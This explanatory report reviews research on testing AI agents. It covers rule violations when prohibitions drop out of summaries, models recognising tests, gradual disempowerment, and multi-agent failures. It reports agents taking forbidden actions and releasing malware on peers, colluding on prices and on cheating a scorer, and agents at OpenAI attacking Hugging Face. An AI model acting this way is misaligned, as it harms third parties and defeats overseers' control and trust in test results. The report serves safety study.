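In one simulated task, an agent had to prepare a plan for returning a failed service to an earlier version. It was not allowed to change the live service, and it had to wait for the person in charge if a preliminary check failed, which it did. The agent changed the live service when the summary omitted the prohibition, but the same model asked for permission when the summary included it.

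The researchers count any unauthorised action that takes effect as loss of control. That is a much lower bar than humans being unable to regain control, so "violation" is a clearer word for what they measured.

Their main experiment switched three conditions on and off: pressure to finish the task, a summary that left out the rules, and access to a forbidden action. They tested all eight combinations on five models and six kinds of work, with five runs of each, or 1,200 runs in all. The table combines the runs with and without pressure, which leaves 300 in each cell.

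| | Forbidden action unavailable | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Rules kept | 0% violations | 9.3% violations |
| Rules dropped | 0% violations | 55% violations |

Neither pressure nor the ability to take a forbidden action produced many violations on its own. Across all conditions, pressure raised the violation rate only from 14.5 to 17.7 percent, but when the rules were gone and the forbidden action was available, it raised the rate from 49 to 61 percent.

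The zeros in the table are weak evidence of good behavior, because a model cannot take an action that the environment does not offer. The comparison between 9.3 and 55 percent is more informative. Even at the lower rate, models broke rules in 28 of 300 runs while those rules were still visible to them.

In a separate experiment, Ying and colleagues applied all three conditions to ten new kinds of work, including refunds, purchasing and account security. The five models committed violations in 62 percent of 250 runs. The rate ranged from 30 percent for hy4-preview to 92 percent for minimax-m2.7. When the researchers restored the rules and changed nothing else, the models committed no violations in another 250 runs.

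In four of the ten kinds of work, the researchers also tested summaries that kept the rules. They saw no violations in 100 runs with these summaries, compared with 87 violations when the summaries dropped the rules, so shortening the text was not the problem in itself.

Suppose a developer tests hy4-preview and minimax-m2.7 on these ten kinds of work with the rules visible to the models. Both get a perfect record, as they did in the experiment, so the developer has no reason to prefer either. But if a customer's software leaves out the rules, one model will break them about three times as often as the other. A perfect record is equally likely from either model, so more runs of the same test would not reveal this difference.

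The model contributes to these failures as well as the software. In a content moderation task, hy4-preview and deepseek-v4-flash both lost the rule against suspending accounts. In the runs described, hy4-preview still asked for approval, while deepseek-v4-flash suspended five accounts. Caution when instructions are incomplete is a property of the model, and a tester can measure it by removing instructions on purpose. How often instructions go missing depends on the product. An assessor needs to know both to estimate the risk, but a test of the model alone can measure only the model's caution.

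The researchers removed the rules deliberately and did not measure how often commercial software removes them by accident, so the 62 percent is not an estimate of how often agents misbehave at work. The environment was also simulated, and agents may behave differently in real use.

The results also show a risk that Huang and colleagues' score misses. Their formula gives a model with no misaligned motive a score of zero, however capable it is. The agents in *The Missing Boundary* were pursuing the legitimate goal they had been given, and nobody had asked them to deceive anyone. They could still do damage because they no longer had the information about where to stop.

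### When a model recognises the test

Even a realistic test may not predict how a model behaves in real use if the model can tell it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. The score was how often a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

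This fits poorly with the "weakly implausible" rating for situational awareness. Uuk and colleagues doubted some earlier findings because models might have memorised public tests. Memorisation matters when judging how well a model understands its own situation, but much less when judging whether test results carry over to real use. A model that recognises a test from memory can change its behaviour just as easily as one that works out it is being tested.

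In the first section's example, 21 clean runs lowered the chance that the model is dangerous from 10 percent to 3.6 percent. Now suppose that a dangerous model, which would otherwise misbehave in 5 percent of runs, recognises 80 percent of the test runs as tests and behaves well in all of those. It would misbehave in only 1 percent of test runs, and would get through all 21 without a violation about 81 percent of the time. The clean runs would then lower the chance that the model is dangerous only to 8.3 percent. More runs would still help if recognition varied at random from run to run, but not if something in the setup let the model recognise the test every time.

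A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise tests, and they asked the models directly, so they treat their scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found little effect on reasoning models' behaviour when the models say they are in a test. The models in Huang and colleagues' study averaged 0.71 on situational awareness but only 0.18 on sandbagging (deliberately hiding what they can do).

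OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* notes that Apollo Research gave this awareness as one reason it could not properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6. Testers cannot solve the problem by discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5 often recognised evaluations but did not always say so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and asks readers to consider the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

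A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave because it believes it is in a simulation, where its actions have no consequences. A bad test result would then be weaker evidence about real use, provided the model can tell a simulation from real use. Mythos 5 failed to tell the difference when it uploaded its malicious package to a real software repository.

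## Why does gradual disempowerment leave little trace in tests of a model?

Gradual disempowerment can happen without any model misbehaving, so even a perfectly realistic test environment would reveal little about it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this slow loss of human influence with the abrupt takeovers that AI safety researchers discuss more often.

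### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, governments and cultures mostly give people things they want, such as food, roads and entertainment. They think this is neither automatic nor certain to last.

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people's interests partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people to function. A company needs workers who turn up, an army needs soldiers who follow orders, and a government needs taxpayers with incomes, so an institution that treats these people badly enough damages itself. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever existed without it.

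"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that AI could end institutions' dependence on people, and that people would then also be less able to steer institutions deliberately. A strike puts no pressure on an employer who does not need the strikers. A boycott by people without wages costs a company little, and a government with automated police has less reason to fear a protest.

AI could also worsen existing problems. A media company may earn more from material that keeps people scrolling than from material they are glad to have seen. AI systems could follow that incentive more effectively than human staff, some of whom would object.

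Changes in the economy, culture and the state also cause changes in one another. Wealth buys political influence, laws shape markets, and culture shapes what voters and customers ask for. People who lose out in the economy can now often push back through politics, for example when voters get a parliament to regulate an industry. If all three systems come to need people less at about the same time, pushing back becomes harder in all of them. Kulveit and colleagues expect the process to end with people unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

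The risk of gradual disempowerment depends largely on how far institutions serve people because the institutions need them. The treatment of pensioners does not show what would happen if hardly anyone worked. Many democracies look after pensioners well although they do little paid work, which could mean that laws and moral beliefs protect people whom the economy does not need. But pensioners also vote, and most of them have children who work.

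Kulveit and colleagues find a partial precedent in rentier states, whose governments live largely on income from natural resources such as oil. These governments depend less on their citizens' work and are often less accountable to them. Norway has remained a democracy despite large oil revenues, but it was already a stable one when it found the oil, so the outcome may depend on what institutions a country has when the new money arrives. The precedent may also understate the danger, because oil states still need human soldiers, officials and engineers, whom sufficiently capable AI could replace.

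### A state that comes to live on AI profits

Governments in advanced economies raise most of their revenue from people's work. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warn that this tax base may erode just when the need for redistribution is greatest. The invented figures below show this happening in one country over 20 years, with today's total revenue set at 100.

| Source of revenue | Today | In 20 years |
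|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | 60 | 10 |
| Taxes on consumption | 25 | 30 |
| Taxes on AI companies' profits | 1 | 150 |
| Other taxes | 14 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 200 |

If everyone with a job stopped working today, the government would lose at least 60 percent of its revenue, whereas the same strike in 20 years would cost it 5 percent of its revenue in lost wage taxes.

The government now has twice as much to spend and can pay everyone a generous income, but citizens need those payments and the government hardly needs their work. Much of the consumption tax it then collects is money it paid out itself.

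AI companies supply three quarters of the finance ministry's revenue, so it begins to treat their requests as urgent. When a town objects to a new data centre, the ministry weighs the town's votes against the money. Officials let AI systems draft legislation because the drafts are good and other countries already do. The laws grow longer and harder to follow, so members of parliament ask AI systems to summarise them. AI also produces most of the country's news and entertainment. People who have never had paid work grow up thinking of the government as something that provides for them, and few expect to have a say in it.

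Eventually a party proposes to restrict AI and give the work back to people. Its opponents correctly point out that this would eliminate most of the state's revenue and much of people's income. The party loses a fair election. People can still vote to restrict AI, but hardly anyone will because doing so has become so expensive.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts control as lost for good only if people have lost the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, and have no realistic means of getting it back. The country in the example doesn't meet that standard, because a majority willing to live on less could still change course. It would meet it if nobody was left who knew how to run the tax office or the power grid without AI.

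The chain could also break earlier. The government could give citizens shares in the AI companies, so that the profits reached them without passing through the treasury. Or officials might keep serving citizens because of law, habit and conviction, even though they no longer needed the citizens' taxes.

### What a tester would find

Suppose a tester examines a model that drafts a country's laws. The model writes a sound bill in minutes, so it scores high on an autonomy evaluation. It lists the bill's drawbacks without being asked, takes no forbidden shortcuts and stops whenever an official tells it to. The tester checks the eight sabotage pathways and correctly finds no sabotage. But with each good draft, parliament has less reason to employ people who can write laws.

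The tester misses gradual disempowerment for four reasons, which correspond to the four questions in the first section. The main cause lies in the state's revenue and in competition between countries, not in the model. One copy of the model that drafts a few bills changes very little. The disempowerment has not happened yet when the model is tested, because the ministry and the voters take years to adjust. No test environment can contain an electorate that has lived on state payments for a generation.

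Suppose two countries buy the same model. One has strong courts, a free press and a law that gives every citizen a share of AI profits. The other has none of these, and its citizens gradually lose their influence. Every test of the model gives the same result for both countries, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, and no number of tests can help an assessor tell which country is in danger.

Tests are slightly more useful for judging whether the process could start at all. Chin models the pathway in three steps: AI with general capabilities is the hazard, the displacement of human labour is the event, and the loss of human autonomy is the consequence. An autonomy evaluation provides evidence only about the hazard. The later steps depend on employers, governments and voters, so Chin expects much of the risk management to come from how society integrates AI and meets people's needs.

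A good result on a propensity evaluation could make gradual disempowerment more likely. A ministry would be more willing to hand its casework to a model that had passed every safety test than to one that lied to officials or ignored their instructions. Good test results may therefore speed up the delegation that this threat model is about, even as they lower an assessor's estimate of the risk of sudden sabotage.

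### Would AI that truly serves its users prevent this?

If everyone had an AI that understood and faithfully pursued their interests, it is hard to see how people could lose their influence without noticing. The AI would warn them and help them resist. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, develops this objection at length.

Its author accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that somebody will still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. People with money also decide what culture gets made, because they pay for it. The leaders of the main governments and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they were about to lose power. There are only a few dozen of these leaders, so they could probably agree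 on how to prevent it.

The author therefore thinks the likely result is extreme concentration of power among a small group of owners, executives and officials. All humans could still lose power even if AI were aligned, but the author guesses that this is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The author also questions whether handing decisions to aligned AI would be bad, given how selfish and incompetent people can be. Since the process is slow, people could also use AI to help them respond as problems emerged.

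Kulveit and colleagues reply that institutions could drift away from human interests even if each AI system pursued the goals it had been given. In the example, each model does its job well for the ministry or company it serves, but nobody has given any of them the job of keeping citizens influential.

They do see some promise in personal AI, and recommend developing AI delegates that represent people faithfully and can keep up with the competition. Defenders of the argument doubt this would be enough, because corporations and states would have AI delegates too. Today a person who sues a large company faces better-paid lawyers, but both sides rely on human brains, and a clever individual sometimes wins. If thinking ability depended on how much computing power each side could buy, the individual would usually lose. A company could also build its AI systems to work together, while millions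 of personal delegates with different goals might struggle to coordinate.

This reply is convincing about ordinary people, but less so about the few who control companies and states. Nobody has shown in concrete detail how a head of government with honest and capable AI advisers would lose power through gradual disempowerment. The strongest attempt is in the notes, whose author tries to build the best case for the threat model and finds it more convincing than expected. In the author's scenario, hundreds of companies compete to sell slightly misaligned AI. Customers prefer products that flatter them and play down long-term risks, and they adopt beliefs that justify this choice. People who insist on truthful AI keep some control for a while, but they become a shrinking minority.

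Tests of the drafting model would look the same whether all humans lose influence or only most of them. It matters more for testing whether gradual disempowerment requires slightly misaligned AI. If it does, tests for flattery and misleading advice regain some value because they examine one of its causes, but not if it happens just as easily with perfectly honest models.

### How quickly institutions change

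The threat model also assumes that AI will replace people throughout society. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. Models have improved quickly enough to make that assumption reasonable, but institutions may take much longer to change.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of the transformation more than progress in capabilities will. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to go through years of clinical trials. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as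 Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor described advanced AI as a "normal" technology in the sense that electricity and the internet are.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. Much of the work in a ministry or a court is open-ended, so this gap, while it lasts, would slow the replacement of people there by AI.

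If institutions limit how quickly AI displaces people, there is more time to notice gradual disempowerment and respond, which supports the objection that society can deal with the problems as they emerge. It also makes model tests less useful for forecasting the process. A rising autonomy score would be a fair guide to how soon AI would displace people if capability set the pace. But if institutions set it, displacement could happen decades apart in two countries with access to the same models.

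Slow change can still go unnoticed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces may lose control in steps too subtle for anyone to detect before people have ceded their authority.

Some of the slow steps also give people influence. A regulator who takes a year to examine a drug delays its benefits, but can reject the drug during that year. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform such institutions so that AI's benefits arrive sooner, and they ask, for example, whether computer simulation could replace some drug testing. Such a reform could leave the regulator with better evidence and the same authority, or with nothing left to decide. Anyone tracking gradual disempowerment would need to know which had happened, and could not learn this from the speed of approvals.

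### What 1.5 million conversations can show

Because tests before release reveal so little, researchers have started to study how people use AI after release. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

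They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions do not fit their values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, in three categories:

- Reality distortion: the AI could lead a user to false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is plotting against them.
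- Value judgement distortion: the user leaves moral judgements to the AI, for example by asking whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion: the user leaves personal decisions to the AI, for example by sending a partner messages that it has written word for word.

A small model first filtered out conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe in each category. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its own summary of the study:

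| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases were rare, but a great many people use AI. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

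About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential in at least one category, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. The risk was also higher when users were vulnerable, emotionally attached to the AI, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability.

In some conversations, the researchers found signs that disempowerment had actually occurred. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it or otherwise shown that they held it. In about 1 in 5,600, they seemed to have acted in a way that did not fit their values. Some had sent messages drafted by Claude to a partner or relative and immediately regretted it. These figures are probably too low, because people do not always return to a chat to report what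 happened.

The severe rates are less certain than the large sample suggests. When the researchers compared Opus 4.5 with human raters, over 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of the human rating, but this standard counts a moderate case rated as severe as a success. Moderate action distortion is more than 50 times as common as severe, so if the model wrongly rated just 2 percent of moderate cases as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a severe rate of about 1 in 5,650, roughly the whole rate the study reports.

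### What users thought of these conversations

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers instead looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Signs of actual disempowerment also rose in the summer but fell towards the end of the period.

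The rise began soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued over several months, so the release cannot explain it alone. People may have grown more comfortable discussing personal problems with Claude. The users who leave ratings may also have changed. For example, as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people complain about failed code, and personal conversations make up more of the remaining feedback. Sharma and colleagues could rule out only one explanation, that people had just moved to riskier topics, because the rates also rose within those topics.

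Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favourably than average in all three categories. Their ratings were below average when there were signs that a value judgement or an action had actually gone wrong. But when users had apparently come to believe something false, they still rated the conversations highly, presumably because they did not know it was false.

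This matters for training, because developers use human ratings to teach models what people prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts meant to draw out disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce up to 32 answers to each, and had the preference model pick the best. Its picks were about as disempowering as answers chosen at random. Training with this preference model would probably not make the problem much worse, but it would not fix it.

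All of this concerns individuals, whereas the researchers describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural. By their definition, a prisoner can be situationally empowered if they see the world accurately and act on their own values, and so can a citizen whose vote no longer affects anything. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if people need that skill to understand the world or act on their values.

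Sharma and colleagues nevertheless suggest a connection to gradual disempowerment. They expect teams of people and AI to compete with people before AI systems do so on their own. If the people in these teams let AI replace their judgement, and the teams win because they are faster, important work could drift away from human values while humans still officially do it. The study cannot show whether this is happening, because it covers only consumer accounts, looks at each conversation separately, and excludes the technical work in which AI is most likely to replace someone's labour. It provides better evidence about whether individuals trust Claude too much than about whether institutions such as ministries do.

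### Tests of whether a model supports human agency

Some of the same behaviour can be tested before release. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests six ways a chatbot can support people's ability to shape their own future. For each behaviour, an AI model wrote 500 test messages from imaginary users. Another model, OpenAI's o3, graded each answer out of ten, deducting points for each fault. The researchers tested 25 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, which were among the newest.

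| Behaviour | What the test rewards | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial information that the user left out | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respecting a user's unusual values | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false claim in the user's message | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39% |
| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving the answer away | 34% |
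| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become a user's partner or personal adviser | 33% |

The tests of important decisions come closest to gradual disempowerment. A user asks the model to make a decision, such as whether to quit a job, and promises to act on the answer. In early trials, models always left the decision to the user, so the researchers added reasons for the model to decide, such as stress. Models then typically hesitated but recommended a course of action. Anthropic's models scored 60 percent on average and xAI's 18 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored only 3.5 percent.

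A model can lose points on these tests for doing what the user asks, so they can detect problems that ordinary safety tests miss, and a perfectly obedient model would not pass them all. xAI's models did well on the behaviours that go with following instructions and worst on the two that most require resisting the user.

But the scores depend on contested ideas about agency. For example, someone might reasonably want a chatbot to guess what they mean instead of asking. When 468 people graded some of the answers, they often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. Agreement between the grading model's grades and the human average was higher, at 0.58. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to treat the scores as a target.

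Results for one model may also poorly predict results for the next. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 percent on maintaining social boundaries, but Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 percent. Nothing suggests that the newer models were less able to decline a relationship, so the change probably came from how Anthropic trained them.

Each test is a single message, so it cannot show how a person comes to rely on a model over months. It also assumes that the user is the person whose agency is at stake, but in the imaginary country the user is a ministry. A drafting model could score 100 percent by asking the ministry clarifying questions, correcting its mistakes and leaving every final decision to an official. If that official approves 300 documents a day without reading them, the score does not measure who is really deciding. Even if every model in the country scored 100 percent, the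 state would still get three quarters of its revenue from AI companies.

### Signs in the labour market and beyond

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring society directly. For the economy, they propose tracking how much of national income goes to AI rather than to labour or ordinary capital, and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. For culture, researchers could measure how much of what people watch and read comes from AI. For the state, they could track the complexity of new laws and the role of AI in writing them.

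Few of these figures exist yet, but there are good statistics on jobs. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict (described in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. RAISE US is a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI and is backed by two dozen large companies and philanthropies (Rockefeller Foundation, *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US*).

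This is roughly what an assessor would expect to see if AI were starting to replace office workers, since companies often find it easier to leave a post empty than to dismiss someone. But the report names AI only as a possible cause. Others include the sharp rise in interest rates by 2023 and overhiring during the pandemic. The timing also counts against AI as the only cause, because in April 2023 GPT-4 was about a month old and no model could do more than a small part of most office jobs.

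The size of the gap also depends on the trend line. If the trend covered 50 million jobs, an error of 2 percent would account for a million of the missing 1.5 million. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs* warns that standard statistics can be poor at capturing work that emerges from new technologies, so the count may also miss some new jobs.

Comparing occupations and companies could narrow down the cause. If AI caused the drop in hiring, the drop should be largest in the occupations whose tasks AI does best, especially at companies that use it heavily. If interest rates caused it, the drop should be largest at companies that depend on borrowing, whether or not they use AI. These comparisons would be imperfect, because technology companies tend to adopt AI early and are also sensitive to interest rates.

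If AI did cause the whole gap, that would show it can displace labour on a large scale, an early step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument, but not that Americans had lost influence over their government or culture. People who never got an office job can still vote, organise and take other work, and the rest of the economy was adding jobs.

Figures on AI adoption have the same weakness. A company that uses AI to check spelling and a company that lets it decide whom to hire both count as users. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that neither more automation nor more dependence is enough to show disempowerment. Disempowerment depends on whether people can still challenge decisions and change the arrangements.

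That is harder to count, but not impossible. A government could record how often officials overrule an AI system's recommendations and how many appeals against automated decisions succeed. It could also switch the systems off for a day to see which services staff can still run. None of these measures is decisive alone. Officials might overrule a system less often because it had improved or because they had stopped checking, so someone would also have to plant known errors and see whether the officials caught them.

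*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that studies following the same systems over time might detect disempowerment before its worst effects arrive. Researchers would first need to define disempowerment more clearly, including how to distinguish AI that helps people do their work from AI that displaces their influence. They would also need some idea of the point after which people could no longer regain that influence.

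## What do groups of agents do that single-agent tests do not predict?

Multi-agent dynamics should be easier to test for than gradual disempowerment, because a tester can easily run several copies of a model together but can't reproduce an electorate in a test environment. Developers still rarely test for them. With each new model, developers publish a system card that describes its tests. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson could name only two kinds of multi-agent test in these cards as of August 2026. One is Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing vending businesses, and the other is a set of basic tests of how well Claude Opus 5 works in groups.

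Anderson, a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that safety often fails to "compose", meaning that a group can lack a good property that all its members have, or have a dangerous one that none of them has. For example, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond have shown that agents can each accept correction from humans and still resist it as a group. In a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers divided the work among Claude agents so that each piece looked harmless. That was misuse, since people directed it, but checking agents one at a time would have the same weakness if the agents divided up the work themselves.

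### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts the failures of groups of agents into three types. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals work against one another. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should not, for example when rival sellers fix a price. Experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) produced all three.

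To study miscoordination, Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two investments. The facts that all the agents shared favoured the wrong option, while individual agents held the facts that should have decided the question. The agents discussed the choice and then voted, in 400 episodes per model. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so a single-agent test would have rated these models as almost perfect at the task.

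In the conflict experiment, Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to translate one program, each into a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. They soon took one another for saboteurs, locked one another's accounts and released self-replicating malware. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent forced the others out or the conflict did not end, whereas 98 percent of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

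Agents can reach a truce without putting humans back in charge. In many runs the agents cleaned up their malicious code and asked for a person to step in. But in several Mythos 5 runs they held an unauthorised contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers gave up the task their user had set them. The agent working in Rust steered the contest towards measures on which Rust was likely to win.

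To test for collusion, Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents could write to one another privately, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Without a private channel, they matched prices to the penny through a public list. The explicit agreement is clearer evidence of collusion than the price matching, because shopkeepers also match prices they see in a competitor's window.

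Hammond and colleagues also name seven risk factors that make such failures more likely:

- Information asymmetries: agents know different things, and may withhold or misstate them.
- Network effects: connections between agents let a local change travel a long way.
- Selection pressures: training or competition favours some behaviours, such as ruthless bargaining.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents react to one another's reactions, as when automated traders turn a small fall in prices into a crash.
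- Commitment and trust: agents cannot rely on one another's promises, or can make threats that they are bound to carry out.
- Emergent agency: the group acts as if it had goals or abilities that no member has.
- Multi-agent security: an attacker can use one agent to reach others, or spread an attack over many of them.

Most of these factors describe relations between agents, so tests of a single agent cannot measure them. Selection pressures are a partial exception, because training changes the model itself. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist exploitation by other agents and to do well in business, Claude lied and formed illegal cartels in Vending-Bench Arena. Anderson reports that this behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, when Anthropic left out that training.

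### How a rare habit spreads

Network effects can be put into numbers. Suppose a tester has an agent work beside a scripted peer that proposes a forbidden shortcut, and the agent joins in 2 percent of runs. In real use, every agent that joins goes on to propose the shortcut to others. The number of new joiners that each one produces is, on average:

new joiners = chance of joining × number of agents reached

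At a joining rate of 2 percent, a joiner that reaches 10 others produces 0.2 new joiners on average. One initial case then leads to only 0.25 further cases in total, and the practice dies out. If each joiner reaches 200 others, it produces 4 new joiners, and the fifth round alone adds more than a thousand. The practice can keep growing once each joiner reaches more than 50 others.

The tester measured the chance of joining, but the number of agents reached depends on how customers connect their agents. A score of 2 percent is equally likely under both outcomes, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. If the copies never interacted, and each took the shortcut unprompted 2 percent of the time, an assessor could expect 200 cases among 10,000 copies.

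This calculation simplifies how real groups behave. Growth slows when joiners start to reach agents that have already heard the proposal, and a single agent could end the growth by alerting a human. But an agent may be more willing to join when 50 peers have already joined than when one peer proposes joining, in which case a test with a single scripted peer would underestimate how likely agents are to join.

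Copies of a model can also fail together without communicating, because they tend to make the same choices. When Anthropic had 30 agents start building a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their working copy of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. They all tried to push their own jobs through, and in one run the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests.

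The same single-agent failure rate can lead to scattered failures or to many copies failing at once. Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each handle one case a day and take a shortcut in 2 percent of cases. If chance decides each case separately, about 20 copies will take the shortcut on any given day, and almost never more than 35. But if the model always takes the shortcut in 2 percent of situations and never in the rest, and all the copies face the same situation each day, then all 1,000 will take it on about one day in 50 and none will on the other days. The average is still 20 a day, but safeguards that can cope with 20 cases may not cope with 1,000. A single-agent test can help tell these patterns apart if the tester runs each situation many times and checks whether the failures cluster in a few of them.

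### The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of challenges that measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself. OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work separately. About 1,200 of them made contact on a message board that OpenAI had not approved and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that about 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted six days.

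These figures come from an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to their post, which beSpacific republished as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July.

The agents seem to have had a narrow aim. Much of the discussion on the board was about challenges that appeared impossible to solve, and the agents looked for ways to trick the program that scored their answers. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports the investigators' view that the attack grew out of this work and was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that did most of it. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying it had trained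 the research model for abilities including persistence and collaboration among agents.

This was collusion in Hammond and colleagues' terms, because the agents cooperated on a test that each was supposed to take alone. The board also seems to have made the agents more willing and more able to attack. Anderson describes one agent that gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue, and others that used techniques their peers had posted. OpenAI once cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set it up again. As of 26 August, Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report the group or stop it.

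Of the 1,200 agents that saw the board, 700 (58 percent) joined in. Anderson thinks agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, so these 1,200 were probably more willing than the rest from the start. 58 percent is therefore probably too high an estimate of the chance that a typical agent would join in after hearing from such a group. The silence of these agents is also weak evidence about whether a typical agent would raise the alarm, because the agents most likely to object may never have seen the board.

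### What single-agent tests could have shown OpenAI

Tests of one agent could have shown that these models can break into computer systems, which ExploitGym is meant to test, and what a model does when it cannot solve a challenge honestly. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested the latter in *Instrumental Choices* by blocking the proper way to do the task. A tester could do much the same by giving a model an unsolvable hacking challenge and leaving the scorer unprotected.

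OpenAI had some evidence of this kind. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that agents in one training run had increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment. OpenAI later concluded that its training may have unintentionally reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack.

OpenAI could have used such results to estimate how many agents would start to misbehave. If one agent in 100 targets the scorer when it meets an unsolvable challenge, a few hundred test runs would probably reveal this. OpenAI could then predict about 300 such agents among 30,000.

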